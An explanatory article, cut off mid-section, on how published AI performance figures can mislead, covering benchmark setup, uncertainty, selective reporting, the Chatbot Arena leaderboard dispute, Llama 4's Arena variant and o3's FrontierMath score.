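# Misreporting of AI system performance and how it is discovered

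## What a performance figure claims and when it is a misreport

Companies, research laboratories and public bodies publish claims about how well their AI systems work, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right, the share of tumours a program finds, or an assurance that a product is safe. Buyers, doctors and regulators can seldom repeat the measurements, so they act on the published claims. A claim is a misreport when it leads a reasonable reader to believe something false about the system's performance. Work on misreporting draws on statistics, medical testing, law and the philosophy of lying.

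*Reported performance* is what a developer or institution says a system achieves, as a number or an assurance. *Performance in use* is what the system achieves in practice, for the people and under the conditions it encounters. The *gap* is the difference between them. A system can perform better or worse in use than reported, and the cause can be innocent, so a gap alone does not show misreporting.

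### What "90% accurate" leaves open

If a company announces that its system is "90% accurate", nobody can check or use the claim without knowing at least five things: the version of the system, the tasks or people in the test, the test conditions, the scoring rule and the uncertainty in the figure.

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a figure describes. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) merged about 102,000 published results into one database and had to reconcile labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". NAAIMES, an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, also warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosting companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and asks evaluators to record the host along with the version.

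For language models, the tasks usually come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that gets 90 of 100 sums right, at one point per sum, scores 90%. According to Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, researchers take the tasks to represent some wider ability, which can mislead readers. Reuel and colleagues trace a score of 0.994 "on MATH", a well-known mathematics benchmark, to the advanced-math part of a version called MATH-500. Even a correctly labeled percentage can be read in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the larger universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy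 but not in generalized accuracy.

Test conditions include the *harness*, the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and number of attempts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress in models.

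Other measurements suggest that example is untypical. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses and also reran them with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the larger of their programming task sets, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the test did. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), with three models and 642 tasks, attributes 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The choice of harness probably makes little difference to most scores and a large difference to a few, and a reader cannot tell which scores are affected unless the harness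 is disclosed.

*Test-time compute*, the amount of computation a model may use on each question, is another condition. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increased scores by an average of 11.7 points, give or take 11.0. That test used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. A test with a low token limit can therefore understate the performance a customer would get with a higher one, at least on some kinds of task.

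In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the success rate as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), where model M follows procedure π on tasks D, given the information I it has access to, the environment E, the harness H and the budget B. They treat a measured rate as a property of that whole configuration rather than an intrinsic property of M.

The scoring rule can change a model's score substantially even when its answers stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. The questions come in families of four close variants. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% under the usual rule, which counts a single try. It scored 100% if one success in sixteen tries at a family was enough, and 80.5% if all sixteen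 had to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fell less under the strict rule, from 97.8% to 92.4%. Small error rates compound over repeated tries, so a model that is right 99% of the time, independently on each try, gets sixteen in a row right only 85% of the time. The single-try score matters to somebody who asks one question and reads the answer, but a firm that leaves the model running unattended should care about the strict rule.

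That leaves uncertainty. The questions in a test are a sample of those the testers might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures how far the score would typically move. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. On 5,000 questions the standard error is 0.4 points. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. On one reading benchmark, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found the correct standard error to be three times the naive one. And it covers only the luck of the draw. A test on 5,000 unsuitable questions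 has a very small standard error.

### What an alarm is worth

For systems that raise alarms, "accuracy" also leaves open which measure is meant. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it clears. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are right. Evaluators of language models often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Which one matters depends on the job. In NAAIMES's example of hiring software, an employer afraid of missing strong candidates wants recall, while one who wants to filter out unqualified candidates wants precision.

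Larkspur, an invented program, flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Its maker tests it on 1,000 photographs, half of which show melanomas. Clinics then use it on patients of whom 2% have melanoma. Suppose, generously, that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | Maker's test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas among them | 500 | 20 |
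| Melanomas flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 16% |

Nine in ten alarms are right in the maker's test, but only about one in six is right in the clinic, where harmless moles are so common that a 10% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. Accuracy is also a poor guide in such a clinic, because a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

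### The definition and a hard case

*Misreporting* is a statement or omission that leads a reasonable reader to a false belief about performance, whether or not anyone intended it. A reasonable reader knows what people in their position ordinarily know and reads with ordinary care.

Suppose Larkspur's maker prints only "90% accurate" on its sales page. The figure is true, and it also holds in the clinic, so there is no gap in the quantity the maker named. But every buyer takes it to mean that nine in ten flagged patients have melanoma.

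Under the definition, this is misreporting, even though the number is true and there is no gap in accuracy. The maker knew that half its test photographs showed melanomas and that clinics see far fewer, and it left out the fact that would have let buyers do the calculation. The maker could argue that the page uses "accuracy" in its standard sense and that the faulty inference is the buyers' own. That defence would be persuasive if only a few buyers had made the mistake, but all of them did, including the careful ones, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

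The maker would not have misreported if the page had said, beside the figure, that about one alarm in six will be right in a typical clinic, even if every buyer skipped the line. A gap that the maker states openly is also not a misreport. If the line is instead deep in a technical manual, the answer depends on who buys. A hospital with a statistician on its purchasing committee can fairly be expected to find it, but a family doctor who works alone probably cannot. Applying the definition therefore still requires a judgement about what the buyer can be expected to find.

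### Neighbours of misreporting

Of the things that resemble misreporting, sampling noise is the easiest to distinguish from it. If Larkspur gets 90 of 100 photographs right one week and 87 of another 100 the next, chance alone can account for the difference. Liu and Han cite earlier measurements in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on a programming benchmark differed by up to 6 points. A maker misreports performance when it presents noise as a real difference, for instance by advertising a 2-point lead that the next run might reverse.

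An honest error can still produce a misreport, because "misreport" describes the statement, not the intent of the person who made it. If a bug in the grading software turns a true 80% into a published 90%, readers believe something false. The figure is then a misreport, but it is not fraud, because nobody was dishonest. If the maker catches the mistake before publication, no one is misled.

A maker may lower a performance figure because someone found faulty questions in the test, or because a new version behaves differently. If the maker described its test fairly and no fault in the test had distorted the original score, the lower figure does not show that the original was a misreport when it was published. Treating every revision as an admission of misreporting would also give makers a reason never to revise their figures.

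Vague praise ("powerful", "world-class") usually doesn't count as a performance claim, because no measurement could show it to be false and a reasonable reader forms no definite belief from it. "Fewer errors than a specialist" does count, even without a number, because somebody could test the comparison. A forecast concerns a system that does not exist yet, so "Larkspur will reach 95% next year" is not a misreport merely because next year's version reaches 91%. It becomes one if it leads readers to a false belief about the present, such as that a version close to 95% is already running in the laboratory.

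### From false statement to failure to correct

Misreports differ in how much of the false belief comes directly from the maker's words. The *false statement* is at one end of this range, as when Larkspur scored 80% and the page lists 90%.

A *half-truth* is an accurate statement that misleads because it is selective. The LessWrong post *a criteron for deception* holds that most purposeful misrepresentation takes this form, using statements that are "technically compatible with reality". For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, includes a model result with a mean score of 47.3% over several runs and 68.8% in the best run. A developer who reported only the 68.8% would be giving a real result, but most readers would take it for typical. The standard requires, at a minimum, a measure of statistical uncertainty beside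 such figures.

An *omission* leaves out information in a way that leads the reader to assume something false. A missing setting makes a result a misreport only if knowing it would change what a reasonable reader believes. If every missing setting counted, almost the whole field would be misreporting. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and that developers reporting on their own models did worse than outsiders. Conventions are also still young, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

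Reuel and colleagues compared results that several organisations had reported on the same measure for the same model, and found that the scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Differences in setup can produce such divergence honestly, and the threshold makes no allowance for sampling noise, so this proportion is not a rate of misreporting. Such comparisons are also rarely possible, because only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

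*Failure to correct* occurs when a maker leaves up a statement that was fair when made but no longer is. Suppose clinics switch to a new camera and Larkspur's sensitivity drops to 70%. The maker receives complaints but leaves the old figure on the page. Readers assume the page is current, so leaving the figure there misleads them.

This order roughly follows how hard each kind of misreport is to prove. One test record can expose a false statement, but to establish a failure to correct, an investigator has to find out what the maker learned and when. The order does not rank blame, on which philosophers disagree. According to the abstract of *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, an article in *The Journal of Ethics*, some see lying as a distinctive wrong, and others see deliberately leaving out relevant truths as morally equivalent to it.

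### Does misreporting require intent?

Ordinary speech suggests that misreporting requires an intention to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines a dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition, which also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, but notes that several philosophers now deny that a lie needs an intention to deceive. Deception is more closely tied to intention. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines it, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs.

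There are also practical reasons to consider intent before calling an error misreporting. The word sounds like an accusation, and a laboratory that makes a mistake in good faith does not deserve the same label as one that invents results. If every honest mistake brings the charge, cautious developers may publish less, which would leave readers worse off. Intent often matters in law too, as does whether a misstatement was important enough to affect a decision.

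However, a wrong figure affects the people who rely on it in the same way whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. A clinic that trusts the figure sends the same patients home whether it was falsified or came from a spreadsheet error. Intent is also hard to establish from outside. In *The Benchmark Trap*, a critique of benchmarking culture, Branford and Kraft (2026) call widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove, and argue that harm can come from practices that are each defensible, without explicit wrongdoing by anybody. For example, an engineer at a company picks a sensible test set, a manager picks the clearest number, and a copywriter cuts the caveat for length. Together they give the public a false impression that none of them intended.

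If misreporting required intent to deceive, the definition would also exclude claims made with indifference to the truth. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* discusses what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which involves not caring whether one's statements are true. A vendor who prints "99% accurate" because competitors do, without having run any test, may not intend to deceive anyone, but it would be odd to excuse him for that reason.

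Because the definition leaves out intent, it misses attempted frauds in which the invented figure turns out to be right. Suppose Larkspur's maker invents its 90% without testing anything, and an outside test later happens to find 90%. The maker meant to deceive, and buyers were wrong about the evidence, but their belief about performance was true. Such luck is presumably rare, whereas unintended false impressions are common, so leaving intent out still seems justified.

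Misreporting is therefore better defined without reference to intent, as any statement or omission that gives a reasonable reader a false belief about performance. "Fraud" and "deception" apply only where there is evidence that somebody meant to mislead.

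## Publishing only the best results

*Selective reporting* means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. It usually misleads by omission, since every published number may be accurate. A developer can select among repeated runs of one test, variants of a model, or benchmarks.

The easiest way to publish only the best results is to run a benchmark several times and report the highest score. Liu and Han cite a 6-point spread over ten runs, and with that spread the best run would typically score about 3 points above the average. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that testers also make many choices when setting up a benchmark, such as how to word the prompt. A developer who tries several wordings and keeps the highest score in effect has more runs to choose from. The score would not be misleading if the developer labelled it "best of ten" and printed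 the average beside it.

### The best of N noisy scores

Suppose a company tests N equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the same true value μ plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard error σ. The highest score falls below some value x only if all N scores do, so the probability of that is the single-score probability raised to the power N. Averaging over this distribution gives

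expected best score = μ + c(N) × σ

where c(N) depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested (N) | c(N) | Average inflation if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 |

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the best score, that score is on average 20 points too high. The first ten versions add about 15 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds fewer than 3.

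Ordinary error bars do not account for selecting the best score. On average, the best of 27 scores is too high by about half the width of a 95% confidence interval, so the interval around it misses the true value about half the time instead of one time in twenty.

In practice the versions differ, and the winner is partly lucky and partly better. If their true abilities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the winner's expected lead over the average version splits into two parts:

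real advantage = c(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = c(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Luck accounts for a larger share of the winner's lead when the candidates are closer in true ability. With 27 versions and σ = 10 again, if true abilities also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner appears 28 points better than average, of which 14 are real. If that standard deviation is 30 points, the winner appears 63 points better, of which 57 are real.

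A company that tests 27 versions and releases the best one is doing ordinary product development, and its customers benefit from any real advantage that version has. The score misleads only to the extent that it includes luck or the test rewards something customers don't need. Testing the chosen version again on new questions removes the luck but doesn't fix an unsuitable test.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

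The main dispute about best-of-N selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and whose ranking of language models became one of the most influential. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena, which runs the site, turns these votes, or "battles", into a rating for each model.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It assigns each model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

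P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A leads by about 70 points. If B leads C by the same margin, the method predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of the votes. A user would hardly notice that difference, but it can move a model several places up the table.

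Rating models by votes assumes that the votes each model receives are a fair sample of how it performs. That assumption fails if a company enters many variants, watches their ratings and publishes only the highest, because the highest rating is partly due to luck.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that large companies had been publishing only their best results. They combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and they write that they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

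To find unannounced variants, researchers collected about 5,800 battles between anonymous models on LMArena from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, tested in the weeks before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate LMArena leaderboard for models that handle images. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so these counts are estimates, but LMArena did not dispute the 27 in its reply.

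Singh and colleagues then simulated a provider that tests between 0 and 50 variants with an average rating of 1,200 and keeps the best. The two gains they report are hard to reconcile. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while their description of the simulation gives about 50 points from 20 variants.

In March 2025 they also ran an experiment on the live site, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the Arena they were the same. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

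### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called several of these claims incorrect. Its main objection is that the inflation is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is credible for models with that many votes, because the formula for the best of N gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes split about evenly, the standard error of a win rate is 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6 points and the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14. Ties would lower that gain somewhat by reducing the noise. But LMArena also writes that it had been listing pre-tested models once they reached 2,000 votes, when the standard error is about a fifth larger.

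LMArena is also right that the 100-point figure came from an assumption, since the gain in a simulation of this kind depends on the spread its author chose. The Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve. The published account now describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry ratings, so that criticism seems to concern an earlier version. The note's second criticism, that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, still applies. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a total spread of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest would come from choosing a variant that voters really preferred.

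The Arena also says that new votes remove the effect of luck. This is correct, but it takes time if the old votes still count. A variant that gained 11 points by luck over its first 3,000 votes would keep about half of them after 3,000 more votes, and about 1 point after another 27,000. Launch publicity relies on the first rating.

Both sides describe the result for the identical models accurately. LMArena points out that the two confidence intervals overlap. Each extends about 20 points either way, so a difference of 17 is ordinary noise. This is consistent with the argument Singh and colleagues make, which is that a provider that enters a model twice can keep the higher score, and that even a small amount of noise moved the same model past four competitors.

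The Arena's defence of choosing a truly better variant is harder to judge. It argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if Arena voters want what other users want. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that they do. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he noted that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A company that picks the voters' favourite out of 27 variants may be picking the one whose formatting they like most. Willison also objected that LMArena's first public answer, that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, did not address the cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tried and their scores.

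Singh and colleagues tested how far a developer could tune a model to do well on the Arena. They trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model beat a fixed opponent on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won on 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the winners on ArenaHard. The objection is fair. ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's own, but that correlation is across existing models, and training that raises a model's ArenaHard score may not raise its Arena score by as much. The experiment still gives good reason to think that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving in general.

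Companies receive different amounts of data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total, and they found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 recurred word for word the next month. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the paper had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% of the leaderboard by LMArena's statistics. The two counts differ mostly because of how models are labeled. The paper gives separate figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fully open-source models, and these add up to 38.6%.

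It is unclear whether the Arena favoured large companies. LMArena says that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, that it published its testing policy in March 2024, and that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than OpenAI or xAI tested. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, but their counts don't show whether the Arena turned those laboratories away or they never asked. LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. If so, providers that knew they could do this could have had an advantage even if LMArena refused nobody.

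Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated a ranking of four invented models with a changing mix of tasks, and dropping one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that removals can distort rankings but doesn't measure how far off the real rankings were. LMArena agreed to mark retired models.

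It also agreed to label a model's rating "provisional" if the maker had tested more than 10 models in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. Fresh votes are the right way to correct for luck, but the threshold of 10 models is lenient because, by the formula, the best of 10 equal variants already has about three-quarters of the inflation of the best of 27. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on how many variants a maker could test at a time, for example three, and for every score to be published permanently. Their proposal would also have shown readers how many variants the maker had tried, which the "provisional" label does not.

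### Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) offered two models for download, Scout and the larger Maverick, and credited Maverick with a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The Arena's scale resembles the Elo rating system used in chess. The score ranked second on the leaderboard. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the same position for an unnamed provider that had tested 27 private variants.

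People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the model on the Arena. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, compared the two models' answers and found that they were not close. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the presentation "sneaky" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing result.

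LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The battles support this, as the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

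Luck from testing 27 variants probably explains little of that fall. Luck would normally add 10 to 20 points, and in Singh and colleagues' experiment even a 38-point gap spanned only nine models. Most of the fall must have come from Meta entering a different model from the one it released. The released model was also better than 32nd place might suggest. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

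Meta had a partial defence. Its launch post called the Arena model experimental, as did the model's leaderboard name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta told The Verge that it tested many kinds of variant. But heise also points out that Meta did not say anywhere that the score did not apply to the model people could download. A reader would naturally assume that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick performed much like Maverick. Under the definition of misreporting used here, the word "experimental" was not enough to correct that assumption, so the claim was a half-truth.

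Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied it. He said the uneven quality users reported was due to hosting services that had not yet got the new models working properly. That might explain some complaints about the downloaded models, but not the Arena result, because Meta had used a different version there.

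In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve its scores. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been very upset and had lost confidence in those involved. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

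LeCun was a senior insider, and his account fits what outsiders had already found on the Arena. His phrase "different benchmarks" also suggests that the practice was not confined to one leaderboard. However, he worked in Meta's research group FAIR, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. The generative AI organisation was a separate part of the company, so he may have known of the testing at second hand. He was also leaving to found his own company, on bad terms with Meta's new AI leadership, and the published quotations do not say which scores he meant. Branford and Kraft describe the episode as "admitted manipulation", which is a little too strong, because the admission came from one departing scientist and not from Meta or the people who ran the tests.

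His statement does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial either, because choosing a different variant for each benchmark does not require training on the test questions. If Meta did this, each score could be correct for some Llama 4 model even though no single model achieved them all. A customer who downloaded Maverick would then have been unable to get the combined performance that the launch materials implied.

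### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A company that tests one model once on each benchmark can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. If two models of equal overall ability are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each model is equally likely to lead on any one of them, the chance that each leads on at least five is about 99%. Each company can then publish accurate scores for five benchmarks on which its own model beats the other. Repeating the tests may not expose the problem, because some of the wins may be real, though unrepresentative.

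Developers had wide latitude to publish only their best results when announcing models in 2025. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases that year. Of these, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. A buyer comparing two models from their announcements will often find few benchmarks that both developers reported.

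Developers also disagreed about what a given score meant. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. A relabelled score can fill a gap in a company's table. A reader who sees a good result under "reasoning" may not realise it comes from programming problems.

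Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that AI developers had wholly or partly created and then used to test their own models. Ten were from OpenAI, and more than half dated from 2025. A developer may have a good reason to create its own benchmark, such as needing to measure an ability that no existing one tests. But it can then see how its models perform before deciding which questions to include and whether to publish the benchmark.

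Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for presenting progress. Their data fit that conclusion but do not establish how much selective reporting took place, because the data cover what developers showed, not what they measured and held back. The lack of overlap between highlighted benchmarks also has innocent causes. The sample includes models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, which need different tests. Developers also drop old benchmarks once every good model scores near the top, and 28.1% of the benchmarks in the sample were new that year.

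The study also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Developers usually report results on bias, harm and safety there, so the study's finding that none of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements covered these topics shows what companies choose to advertise, not that they concealed the results.

An investigator needs the unpublished scores to establish directly that a developer published selectively, and usually only the developer has them. Outsiders can search published scores for statistical signs of inflation, or find unreleased variants on a public site, as Singh and colleagues did. A developer could settle the question more easily by announcing its list of benchmarks before running them and then publishing every result.

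## Testing a different system from the one people use

A developer can publish every result it has and still mislead buyers if it tests one system and supplies another under the same name. The two may differ in the model, the computing power or software around it, or the people who do part of the work out of sight. Suppose Larkspur's maker tests a version that compares ten photographs of each mole but sells clinics a version that uses one. The score is accurate for the tested version, but clinics can't get that performance from the version they buy.

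Some mismatch between the tested and released systems is unavoidable, because developers usually test before release and keep changing the product until it ships. A new login screen in the clinic version of Larkspur, for example, would not require the maker to repeat the test. A mismatch becomes misreporting when it changes performance enough to matter to a reader and the maker does not clearly disclose it, as with the customised Llama 4 that Meta entered on the Arena.

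### More computation: o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said it could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Most rival models solved about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

The first explanation is that OpenAI let the model compute for longer. Gülen (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure matching Epoch AI's 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had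 tested.

The second explanation is that the test had changed too (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI used a set of 290 problems from February 2025 and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. If the added problems were harder, the same model would score lower on the larger set.

The larger problem set can explain only so much of the drop. A score of 25% on the original 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would still have scored 15.5%. Chance is unlikely to account for the rest, since a score of 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of less than 2 points. The change in the model or its computing budget probably explains most of the drop, because OpenAI's own lower figure was already near 10%.

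Outsiders could not tell how much each factor contributed without knowing OpenAI's setup. Epoch AI's scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, also differed from OpenAI's, and the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods."

The December claim was close to fair, because Chen described the setting as "aggressive" and nobody could yet buy o3. But a listener could not tell from that word that a more ordinary setting scores less than half as much. The claim became more misleading in April, when OpenAI gave the name o3 to a product that could not reach 25%. A buyer who remembered that figure would naturally apply it to the product. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by printing the released model's FrontierMath score beside the old one.

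OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark caused a separate dispute. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has access to all the solutions except those for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a partner but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them.

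Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that the matter came out after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the link. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it used its access in training o3.

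Besiroglu also wrote that the holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". That was premature, because Epoch AI's fuller statement says it was still finalising the set. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until the model was tested on the holdout problems. So when OpenAI announced the 25% score, Epoch AI had no finished set of problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

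None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. The April result is some evidence that the released o3 had not memorised them, because a model that knew most of the solutions would have scored far above 10%. It is weaker evidence about the December version, which was a different model. Readers of the December announcement could have learned that OpenAI was a partner in the benchmark, but not that it held the solutions. Many would have trusted the score less if they had known.

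### A stronger harness: GPT-6 Astra

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model it released in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening. The benchmark requires a model to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score but also reports 62.7% for the same model with the benchmark's standard harness.

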